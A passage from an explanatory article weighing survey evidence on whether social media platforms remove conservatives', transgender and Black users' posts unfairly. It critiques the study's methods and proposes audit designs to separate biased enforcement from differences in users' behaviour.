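If the conservatives' figures prove bias, then platforms are therefore biased against transgender people too, since that gap in content removals is larger. Accepting the figures as proof of bias against transgender people but not against conservatives requires evidence about what the platforms removed. Haimson and colleagues looked for this evidence in a second survey, in which 207 people from the three groups described their removals.

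Among the 70 conservatives, 20% described content that the researchers judged clearly false and 10% described hate speech. One had written "I hate LGBT" and called it the truth. Among the 66 transgender participants, 21% described posts that a site had removed as adult content even though the posts followed its rules, and one reported losing pictures of cats. Among the 100 Black participants, 11% had lost posts about racism or racial justice. The researchers conclude that removals of conservatives' posts often followed the platforms' rules, while removals of the other two groups' posts were often mistakes or borderline cases.

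That may well be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers judged the posts from participants' descriptions, without seeing the posts themselves. They disclose that they are all politically liberal, and no conservative checked their judgements. The groups also lost some of the same kinds of content, with 14% of conservatives and 11% of Black participants describing removals of adult content that broke the rules. The sample came largely from paid survey panels and deliberately overrepresented minority groups, so the percentages don't describe Americans in general. And because the survey asked only about removals people disagreed with, a group that disagrees with more decisions will appear to have more content removed.

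### Data that would separate the causes

An audit that measures a platform's error rates by group would also distinguish biased enforcement from differences in behaviour, provided that the users who wrote the posts had stated their politics. The annotators should come from both parties and should not see who wrote a post or what happened to it. Their labels would show how often each side breaks the rule. Comparing those labels with the platform's decisions would show whether it treats each side's violations and permitted posts alike.

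Comparing posts that share the same article would provide a further check. If a platform removes a false story more often when Trump supporters share it than when Biden supporters do, the article's content can't explain the difference. The researcher would still have to account for what each user wrote about the story, since some people share false stories to debunk them, and for earlier violations if the platform punishes repeat offenders more severely.

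Biased rules are harder to detect because researchers can't use the written rule as the standard. They could instead have annotators from both parties apply several alternative rules to the same posts, such as one against all false health claims rather than only those about vaccines, and see how the gap changes. If the gap disappears under a broader rule that both sides find reasonable, the platform needs to justify the narrow one. It might argue, for example, that false claims about vaccines do more harm during a pandemic.

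Outsiders can't get most of these data. Anna Lenhart of George Washington University told Jackson that the EU's public database of moderation decisions omits the posts and accounts concerned, and that the United States has no law like the EU's on researchers' access to platform data. Iyer (2024) writes in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* that access has worsened since the 2020 election because Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to study posts, and X raised its fees for data.
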